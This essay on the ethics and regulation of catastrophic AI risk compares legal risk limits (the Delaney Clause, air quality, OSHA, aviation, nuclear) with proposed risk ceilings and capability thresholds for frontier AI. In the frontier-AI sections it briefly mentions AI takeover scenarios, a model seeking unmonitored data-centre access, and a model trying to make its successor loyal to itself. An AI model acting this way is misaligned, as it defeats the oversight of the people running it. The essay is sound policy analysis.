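Francis proposes a compromise. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, while 100 Texans face certain death, and we can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. Both standard views favour the Texans, but Francis would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation. On this view, a small risk of death is serious enough to weigh against a certain death because the person at risk will die if the risk comes about. The low probability makes that person's claim weaker but not irrelevant.

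For AI, this is the most useful version of the idea. It would let a regulator weigh a small risk of catastrophe against the lives that a model's medical discoveries might save, counting expected deaths on both sides, but not against slightly better email, however many people use it. In the invented release decision, the $500 billion of benefits would justify the risk only to the extent that they were comparable to saving lives.

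None of these views settles whether extinction also wrongs the people who would never be born. Some contractualists say it doesn't, because someone who never exists has no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. That could give possible people a claim, though it may be weaker than the claim of someone already alive.

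### When rights give way

Threshold deontology holds that rights can be overridden, but only when enough is at stake. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, but a pilot might be allowed to do something that kills one person if it is the only way to save a million.

The law professor Larry Alexander objected in 2000 that any such threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000, nobody may kill one person to save 999 others, but the killing becomes permissible once one more person is in danger. A smoother rule requires the benefits to be at least some multiple of the harms. If the multiple is ten, the company may not release the hypothetical model, which brings $500 billion of benefits against an expected loss of $100 billion, but it could do so if the chance of disaster fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. This rule is a cost-benefit analysis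 that gives extra weight to harms, and nothing in the theory of rights explains why the multiple should be ten.

The theory gives clear guidance when the gains are modest. For example, a company may not run a real risk of mass death to improve its profits. The theory helps much less when the stakes are enormous on both sides. Someone who fears extinction can use it to justify overriding developers' freedom and property, while someone who accepts Bostrom's argument about the deaths that delay would allow can use it to justify overriding everyone's right not to be put at risk.

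### How courts balance rights

Human rights law absolutely prohibits a few things, such as torture and slavery, but most other rights have limits. Even the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects only against "arbitrary" killing, so police may sometimes use lethal force to stop an imminent threat.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that this right also obliges governments to assess and act on AI's threat to life, including when private companies create the threat. European law offers some precedent. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas, and they had done too little. The court expected them to take reasonable precautions against a known danger, a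 much narrower duty than removing every risk. Applying that duty to a danger that experts dispute would extend it considerably.

When a government restricts a right, many courts apply a proportionality test. Suppose a law forbids companies to publish the weights of models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and a developer claims that this violates its freedom of expression. The court asks:

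1. Does the law have a legitimate aim?
2. Does the ban help to achieve it?
3. Would a less restrictive measure, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, work as well?
4. Is the burden on the developer excessive compared with the benefit to the public?

The last question requires a form of balancing, but unlike cost-benefit analysts, the judges don't have to express everything in money. The government also has to justify the restriction, whereas a cost-benefit analyst treats gains and losses alike. In 2000 the European Commission wrote that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis", as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes. An EU court has also held that the protection of public health takes precedence over economic interests.

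Proportionality can protect AI companies as well as the public. A rights-based legal system doesn't automatically favour strict regulation, because developers have rights too.

### What the EU forbids outright

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain practices, whatever their benefits. Since February 2025 it has forbidden, among other things:

- manipulating people with AI in ways that cause significant harm
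- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet
- inferring the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons.

A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

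Some of the prohibitions contain a balancing test. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but national law can allow it for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. The police must then show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is an easy case for a hard constraint because the victim is a particular person who has not consented, the harm is the purpose of the product, and the legitimate benefits are negligible. A cost-benefit analysis would very probably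 support the ban too, but lawmakers didn't need one to see that a user's enjoyment is no reason to allow these apps.

A frontier model differs in all these respects. It has many legitimate uses, its developer doesn't intend a catastrophe, and nobody can say who the victims would be. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but Article 5 doesn't ban models for posing a risk of extinction.

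In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) recommends a similar division but draws the line elsewhere. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would prohibit runaway development towards superintelligence and regulate other powerful AI. He wants the prohibition to be defined as crisply as possible, and to be practical to verify and enforce. This is demanding because inspectors would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it, whereas they can recognise a nudification app from what it does.

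### Has anyone consented?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new OpenAI model might endanger.

Consent seems to explain much of why some risks are acceptable. But individual consent can't govern a technology that affects everyone, because a single refusal would stop it. Häggström accepts that such a veto would have halted most of the technological progress that made people richer. The alternative is collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and Häggström thinks no country has come close to that.

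In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The proposed ban is a hard constraint with conditions for lifting it. The statement doesn't specify how small the risk must be, how many scientists make a consensus, or which countries' publics must agree, though one country's public can hardly consent on behalf of another's.

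Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has long argued that companies can't be left to decide. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, called voluntary commitments inadequate and proposed a global cap on the computing power used for AI and a multinational body to oversee advanced systems. Miotti and Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, point to reports that OpenAI broke up the team that assesses whether its models are too dangerous, shortly after saying it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of them. This is a good argument against relying on a company's own limits, but it supports binding rules in general. A ban on superintelligence needs the further claim that no binding rules would make it safe enough.

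In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban, but that the government said it was not the right approach.

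Polls suggest that many people would refuse the gamble. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the answers don't show what probability of disaster people would accept in return for, say, a cure for cancer. Aaronson's figure of 2% represents only his own view.

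The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) raises a different complaint about consent in *Suicidal Compassion*. He claims that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce. If AI systems can be happy, enough of them could outweigh the loss of every human being, and on that reasoning the victims' refusal would matter only through its effect on the total. Contractualists reject this exchange because no living person has to accept death for the sake of someone else's happiness.

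This is a serious objection to utilitarianism as a guide for people with the power to risk everyone's lives. It is much weaker against ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which does not count the happiness of hypothetical AIs. Whether utilitarian beliefs drive decisions at AI companies is a factual question, and competition and money could explain the same haste.

### Nobody consented to delay either

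One objection to these appeals to consent is that people who die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to wait. If a government bans a model that would have led to a cure, it harms them without their consent, and most of them live in countries with no vote on the ban. Since both release and delay affect people who object, requiring everyone's consent rules out both.

Dying patients can accept the risks of a new drug for themselves, but not a risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf. Their loss from a delay still matters. Nozick thought that when society forbids someone to do something merely because it might harm others, it should compensate them if the ban leaves them at a disadvantage. His example was an epileptic who may not drive and needs another way to get around. The same reasoning suggests that a government that delays superintelligence owes something to the people waiting for its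 benefits. It could pay for medical research with more limited AI, which would also reduce the harm of the delay by shortening their wait.

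## Legal limits on risk, from zero risk to one in a billion

If people have a right not to face more than a certain level of risk, someone has to set that level. American lawmakers and regulators have been setting such limits since the 1950s. Some allow no risk, while one limit on a workplace chemical leaves about a 1 in 100 chance of death over a working life. Most have been in force long enough to show how they work in practice.

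### The Delaney Clause

Congress adopted the strictest of these limits in 1958. Under the Delaney Clause, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose or the additive's benefits. Congress applied the same rule to colours in food, drugs and cosmetics in 1960.

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, proposed the rule after the FDA allowed small residues of a cancer-causing pesticide in food. He wanted the door to such residues "slammed shut and locked". Zero was a reasonable limit given what scientists knew at the time. In 1960 the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA told Congress that nobody could say how to find a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer. Banning a few colours also seemed to sacrifice little, since Delaney thought their only value was "eye appeal". Gardiner's condition for maximin, that people care little about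 the gains they give up, is much easier to meet for lipstick colours than for frontier AI.

The clause came to cover far more substances as chemical detection improved. By 1979 chemists could measure amounts up to ten million times smaller than they could in 1930, according to *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill 1988). In a 1980–82 food survey, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels that 1955 methods would probably have missed. Laboratories were also testing many more chemicals on animals, and by 1978 they had found over 500 that caused cancer.

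Even so, Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, counted only four occasions on which the agency had used the clause to refuse a substance in food. Companies rarely applied to sell an additive they knew caused cancer, perhaps because the clause deterred them, and a count of refusals would miss that effect. But the law exempted pesticides on raw crops and substances approved before 1958, and officials also found ways around the clause. The FDA decided which animal studies counted as proof, and in 1985 it declined to ban methylene chloride for decaffeinating coffee, although it accepted that the chemical caused cancer in animals.

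### Why zero didn't last

In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, because high doses gave rats bladder tumours. The public was furious, and Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. According to California's health hazard agency, OEHHA, scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, because rat urine has a different composition. President Clinton signed a law ending the warning labels in 2000, according to KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010). Congress turned out to be right about saccharin, but it couldn't have known that in 1977, when it set aside an absolute rule because people wanted the product.

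The FDA then tried to create an exception for trivial risks. In 1986 it approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, with worst-case lifetime cancer risks of 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million. If all 240 million Americans had used Orange No. 17 throughout their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but overturned the approvals "with some reluctance", because Congress had left no room for exceptions. The court pointed out that the clause could make products more dangerous, because a company that can't use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer may switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of poisoning, which the clause doesn't cover.

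Pesticides caused the most trouble under the Delaney Clause. The EPA weighed risks against benefits when it set limits for pesticides on a fresh tomato. But if the residue became more concentrated when a factory turned the tomato into sauce, the clause applied and the permitted risk was zero. In 1988 the EPA tried to exempt pesticides with negligible cancer risks, but the Ninth Circuit refused to allow it in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. The agency's head had warned that farmers might replace them with more harmful ones.

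Congress took pesticides out of the Delaney clause in 1996, in a law that passed unanimously. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* describes the new standard, "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. The EPA had generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million as negligible, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The new standard was looser than the zero-risk rule for processed food but stricter than the old rule for raw crops, which had let a pesticide's benefits justify its risks more easily. By giving up zero risk, Congress was able to apply a strict limit to far more of what people eat. The law kept an exception for pesticides with large benefits, though *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, published in *Resources*, predicted that the EPA would seldom, if ever, use it.

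The clause still applies to colours and other additives. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and cakes, because it causes thyroid tumours in male rats. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. The dose with no harmful effect on the rats' thyroid hormones was about 143 times the highest estimated human intake. (The order gives this margin as 210, which doesn't match its figures.) In a separate statement, the FDA (2025) wrote that the evidence did not support claims that the dye put people at risk. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it.

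The FDA had already ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of tumours in rats. Although the rule was automatic, the dye stayed legal in food for another 35 years, until campaign groups petitioned the agency to apply the rule.

A zero limit is unstable because what it bans depends on how well people can detect small risks. As detection improves, officials have to ban things that hurt almost nobody, avoid looking too closely, or ask for an exemption. All three happened under the Delaney Clause. No AI developer could meet a limit of zero, just as none could meet the strictest version of the precautionary principle.

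### Air quality limits that ignore cost

Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to set national limits for common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. The agency must review the limits every five years, as Ballotpedia's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* explains. In 1997 it tightened the limit for ozone and set the first limits for fine particles, which come mainly from burning fuel. Industry groups sued, arguing among other things that the agency should have considered the cost.

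In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the EPA may consider only health when it sets air quality limits. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, agreed with this reading. He also noted that the Court left in place earlier rulings that let agencies consider costs unless Congress expressly forbids it. The air quality limits are therefore an exception in American law.

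The Clean Air Act does very well on the cost-benefit test that the Court forbade the EPA to apply. In a 2011 study, the agency estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Act would prevent over 230,000 early deaths in 2020. It put that year's benefits at about $2 trillion and the costs at $65 billion, a ratio of about 30 to 1. An earlier study of the years 1970 to 1990 found an even higher ratio.

These estimates have weaknesses. The EPA was assessing its own programme, and about 85% of the benefits in the 2011 study came from valuing the deaths that cleaner air prevents. The study also covered the whole Act, including many rules for which the agency did consider costs. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have been three times the costs. So a limit set without considering costs can still easily pass a cost-benefit test. The ratio suggests that stricter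 limits might have been worthwhile, but it is an average, so it can't show whether the next reduction would have justified its cost.

The law is harder to apply to pollutants with no known safe level, such as fine particles. A duty to protect everyone's health, taken literally, might require a limit of zero, which would mean shutting down most traffic and industry. The Court avoided this by interpreting "requisite" to mean no stricter than necessary. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer added that the EPA had enough flexibility to avoid standards "ruinous to industry".

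The EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. If harm falls steadily as the air gets cleaner, health alone gives no obvious reason to stop at 9 instead of 8. Officials may be taking costs into account without admitting it, in which case the public can't check their reasoning.

Officials also consider costs openly at other stages. States can weigh them when deciding which factories or vehicles must cut their emissions. In 2011 President Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, citing the burden of regulation during an economic recovery.

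### Significant risks and feasible limits at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' exposure to toxic substances. The law requires it to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers serious damage to health, even if exposed for a whole career. In the 1970s OSHA assumed that substances that cause cancer had no safe level, so it set their limits at the lowest level employers could feasibly achieve. In 1978 it reduced the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1, without estimating how many workers would die at the old limit.

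The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, though the five justices in the majority didn't all agree on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens's leading opinion required OSHA to show first that workers face a significant risk. He wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. That leaves a millionfold gap between the two examples, and Stevens said the agency didn't have to calculate the exact probability of harm.

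After the ruling, OSHA estimated that benzene would cause 95 leukaemia deaths among every 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit for 45 years, compared with 10 at 1 part per million. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million. The ruling made OSHA produce much better evidence, but it also left the old limit in force for another seven years. The new limit still allows ten times the risk in Stevens's example, because OSHA doubted that every industry concerned could go lower.

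Textile companies challenged OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. They argued that even when a risk is significant, OSHA must show that a limit's benefits justify its costs. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). It interpreted "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already decided to put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it impossible. Courts have since accepted that a limit can be feasible even if some companies close, as long as the industry as a whole survives.

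Mills installed new machinery that often worked faster and produced less dust, and byssinosis became much rarer. In 1995 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the rule had cost far less than OSHA predicted. An agency that had balanced the predicted costs against the benefits might have chosen a weaker limit.

A feasibility test can still give odd results, because it protects people better when the industry that endangers them is rich. A limit that would cost a very profitable industry $500 million a year and prevent five deaths, at $100 million per death, would fail a cost-benefit test but pass the feasibility test. A limit that would prevent 50 deaths for $100 million but bankrupt a struggling industry would pass the cost-benefit test and fail the feasibility test.

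The words "significant" and "feasible" thus make costs relevant again. "Significant" excuses a regulator from spending money on risks that are too small, and "feasible" stops it from demanding more than an industry can pay. Neither word requires officials to put a price on a life, but if a law on AI required "feasible" safeguards, someone would have to decide how much of its revenue a developer must spend on them.

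### One in a billion per flight-hour

Under American and European aviation rules, any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour.

They derived this number from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That makes one in 10 million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new designs to be at least as safe, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that would be catastrophic:

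1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion for each failure.

The 100 was an arbitrary round number. Nobody calculated what a stricter or looser target would cost.

Manufacturers can't verify the target by flying. They would need about three billion flight hours without the failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in a billion per hour. The world's airliners together fly less than 100 million hours a year, so this would take more than 30 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual components fail and combine the results. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion.

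This calculation is correct only if the failures are independent. If 1% of hydraulic failures have a cause that disables all three systems, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. In 1989 part of an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash landing in Sioux City, Iowa, killed 112 people. To protect passengers even when the estimated probabilities are wrong, regulators also impose a hard constraint. They forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, no matter how unlikely that failure is.

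Accident records can also expose mistakes in the analysis. Boeing expected pilots to correct a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software within seconds, so it didn't classify the malfunction as catastrophic. This meant the one-in-a-billion target didn't apply, and a single faulty sensor could trigger the malfunction. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

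Flying has nevertheless become extremely safe, with roughly one fatal accident for every several million airline flights. This is partly due to the target, but also to crash investigations and better pilot training, and their effects are hard to separate.

### Nuclear safety goals

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis, made an early proposal for a limit on nuclear risk. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), he recommended an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Starr believed that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and society's representatives should choose the limit. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies now estimate the risk and choose the limit themselves.

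In 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals. For people living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal is about 1 in 2 million a year. For deaths from cancer, a similar comparison gives about 1 in 500,000 a year. The commission also uses a working target of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. These goals guide the commission's rules but are not binding limits on each plant. British regulators instead set an upper limit on risk and weigh costs below it.

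To estimate the chance of core damage, analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. They estimate how often each event happens and how likely each safety system is to fail. Then they multiply these estimates along each path to core damage and add up the results. The method is good at finding weak points. A government study in 1975 identified small leaks and human error as major dangers when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Four years later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

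The method is less reliable as a measure of total risk. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 14,000 reactor-years, and accidents had wrecked five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,800 reactor-years, more than three times the American target of one per 10,000. American plants have had only one of these accidents in more than 4,000 reactor-years, so the worldwide rate isn't a fair test of them. If their true risk exactly matched the target, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one such accident in that time. The American record is therefore compatible with the target but can't confirm it.

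### A limit needs something to measure

The limits look very different when we convert them into approximate yearly risks per person:

| Limit | As stated | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace toxins: a risk Stevens considered significant | 1 in 1,000, here spread over a 45-year career | 1 in 45,000 |
| Airliner systems: all catastrophic failures combined | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | 1 in 500,000 for someone who flies 20 hours a year |
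| Nuclear plants: prompt death of a neighbour | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | 1 in 2 million |
| Pesticides: negligible risk of cancer | 1 in a million over a lifetime | 1 in 70 million |

The highest of these risks is about 1,500 times the lowest. Some of the difference is reasonable, since workers receive wages for a dangerous job while a nuclear plant's neighbours may get nothing. But much of it comes from history and the wording of particular laws. AI regulators won't find an established figure for "safe enough" to copy.

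All these limits depend on things people can measure, such as tumours in rats, particles in the air or failures of a hydraulic pump. A workplace inspector measures the concentration of benzene, not the chance that a worker will get leukaemia. Doctors know how the two are related from studying workers who breathed benzene and later died.

Researchers can measure a frontier model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, but they have no comparable record linking those measurements to deaths. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a model's capability is an imperfect proxy for its risk. Regulators could set a ceiling on AI risk as precise as aviation's one in a billion, but inspectors would have no comparable way to check whether a model met it.

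## Risk ceilings and capability thresholds for frontier AI

People who want a fixed limit on frontier AI disagree about what to limit. One proposal would limit the probability of catastrophe, as judged by experts. Others would limit something easier to measure that should rise and fall with the danger.

| Quantity to limit | What someone has to measure | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Experts' judgement of a company's plans and safeguards | Nearly everything, since experience can't show who is right |
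| Capability | Results of tests on the model | How many people would misuse it, and abilities the model hides |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Better methods that get more ability from the same operations |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text | Anything the model learns after its first stage of training |

### One percent per company per month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most explicit ceiling on probability. It concerns a "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The group thinks regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the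 United States ahead of China, but stresses that it is highly uncertain about all of this.

To turn 40% into a monthly limit, we need the hazard rate. A 40% chance of a takeover leaves a 60% chance of avoiding one. With three companies at the frontier for 18 months, there are 54 company-months, and each one has to go well. If *p* is the risk per company per month, and the companies' risks are independent,

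(1 − *p*)^54 = 0.60.

The total hazard is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Dividing by 54 gives 0.0095, so *p* is about 0.94%, which the group rounds to 1%. The same calculation for the full-speed takeoff gives 2.5%, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by about 60%.

The calculation has a weakness. The 18 months is how long a takeoff would last at full speed, but the regulation is meant to slow it down. More months at the same monthly risk mean a higher total, and so do more companies:

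| Companies | Length of takeoff | Chance of takeover at 1% per company per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 42% |
| 3 | 30 months | 60% |
| 6 | 18 months | 66% |

If the rules lengthened the takeoff to 30 months, the ceiling would have to be about 0.57% to keep total risk at 40%. A regulator who cares about total risk should therefore limit it directly and derive each company's monthly share from that limit.

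The AI Futures Project admits that a risk ceiling of 1% a month is in one sense "enormously high" and compares it with aviation's target of one in a billion per flight-hour. Over a month of about 730 hours, 1% is roughly 1 in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times aviation's figure. The risk is also of humanity's permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction, rather than the loss of one aircraft. If three companies each operated at the ceiling, their combined risk would exceed 4.9% in less than two months. That is the most risk Jones's planner would accept in return for faster growth.

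The AI Futures Project's 1% ceiling is a guess at the lowest risk the United States could achieve by acting alone. The group doesn't claim that this risk is acceptable in the way that regulators consider aviation's target acceptable. If China adopted similar rules, the group would respond in kind, and if China sped up, it would relax the limit. The ceiling resembles OSHA's workplace limits, which depend on what an industry can feasibly achieve, except that a rival's behaviour can justify relaxing it, while a company's profits can't.

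Even a 1% risk ceiling might be very hard to meet. A company would need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than anyone expected, or if a model tries to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. Assessors would also need some reason to believe that managers would follow those plans.

### Who would judge the risk?

Under the proposal, several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average exceeded the ceiling would have to reduce its risk.

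A risk ceiling rewards companies for reducing risk. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company mainly needs to withdraw the model and fix the problem. Under a risk ceiling, it would get credit for doing so, and for using a safer design that needs ten times as much computing power. It would get no credit for either under a limit on computing power.

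The group also has serious doubts about it. The estimates are subjective, so the choice of assessors could decide the outcome. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 3% and another puts it at 0.05%. With equal weights the average is 1.5% and the company has to act. If the sceptical assessor gets three times the weight, the average is 0.8% and the company carries on. The gap between these two estimates is much smaller than the one between the concerned experts and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

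Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this. A government official who wanted to punish a particular company could also pressure the assessors, and nobody could prove that the assessors' judgement was biased. The group also worries that a ceiling on near-term risk would give companies little reason to fund long-term safety research.

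Experience would do little to correct a bad estimate. If the true risk were 1% per company per month, three companies would still have a 70% chance of getting through a year without a takeover. Such a year would be weak evidence that the assessors had been too pessimistic, and a correction after a takeover would come too late. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, already writes risk reports with the companies' cooperation, but its Frontier Risk Report doesn't put a number on the risk.

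For these reasons the group considers the risk ceiling the best rule in principle but would introduce it last, starting with simpler limits that an auditor can check.

### If-then rules in companies' own frameworks

Most limits that companies have adopted so far are capability thresholds. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which usually consist of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place, such as security against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company should stop developing or releasing the model until they are.

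OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company reserves its strictest attention for "severe" harms, which its *Preparedness Framework* defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for a catastrophe, at 51 victims.

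The risk a model poses depends on how many people try to misuse it as well as on what it can do. A model might raise a novice's chance of building a working biological weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If ten novices try each year, the yearly chance of an attack rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If one tries every ten years, it rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The risk is about a hundred times higher in the first case, although a test of the model's capabilities would give the same result in both.

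A company that sets a capability threshold must have some view of how much risk is tolerable, though Raman and colleagues note that the threshold can leave this view implicit. Engineers in older industries normally set the tolerance first and derive the thresholds from it. Outsiders can then argue about the tolerance and notice if the company later relaxes it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. For loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than existing safeguards.

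The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took the nuclear industry decades. The reviewers also graded written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by using practices that already exist.

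Vagueness in these frameworks matters more now that laws refer to them. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that promises to pause at a measurable threshold risks a fine if it doesn't. It can avoid that risk by writing only that it "may consider" pausing, and the law gives it no reason to promise more.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how weak a self-imposed limit can be. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version dropped that unilateral commitment, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the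 least careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but dropping the commitment removed the feature that made the policy a hard constraint. Anthropic now asks governments for binding rules, which would at least apply to its competitors as well.

OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, under which "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said that it would announce any such change and would first check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The result of that check depends on what the company compares its own model with.

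### How small steps add up

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk from models already available. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with an appropriate baseline to decide whether the increase in risk is minimal or substantial. This is sensible for a company deciding alone, because if anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding another one denies users its benefits without protecting anyone.

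Trouble starts when the baseline moves. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 0.1% a year, and a regulator allows any release that raises it by no more than a tenth compared with the models already on the market. Every release in this table just passes:

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10% | 10% |
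| 8 | 0.21% | 10% | 114% |
| 16 | 0.46% | 10% | 359% |
| 24 | 0.98% | 10% | 885% |

If six companies each release two models a year, and each release raises the risk by the maximum permitted 10%, the risk rises almost tenfold in two years. If the regulator had instead measured each increase against the original 0.1%, it would have allowed the first release and refused the second.

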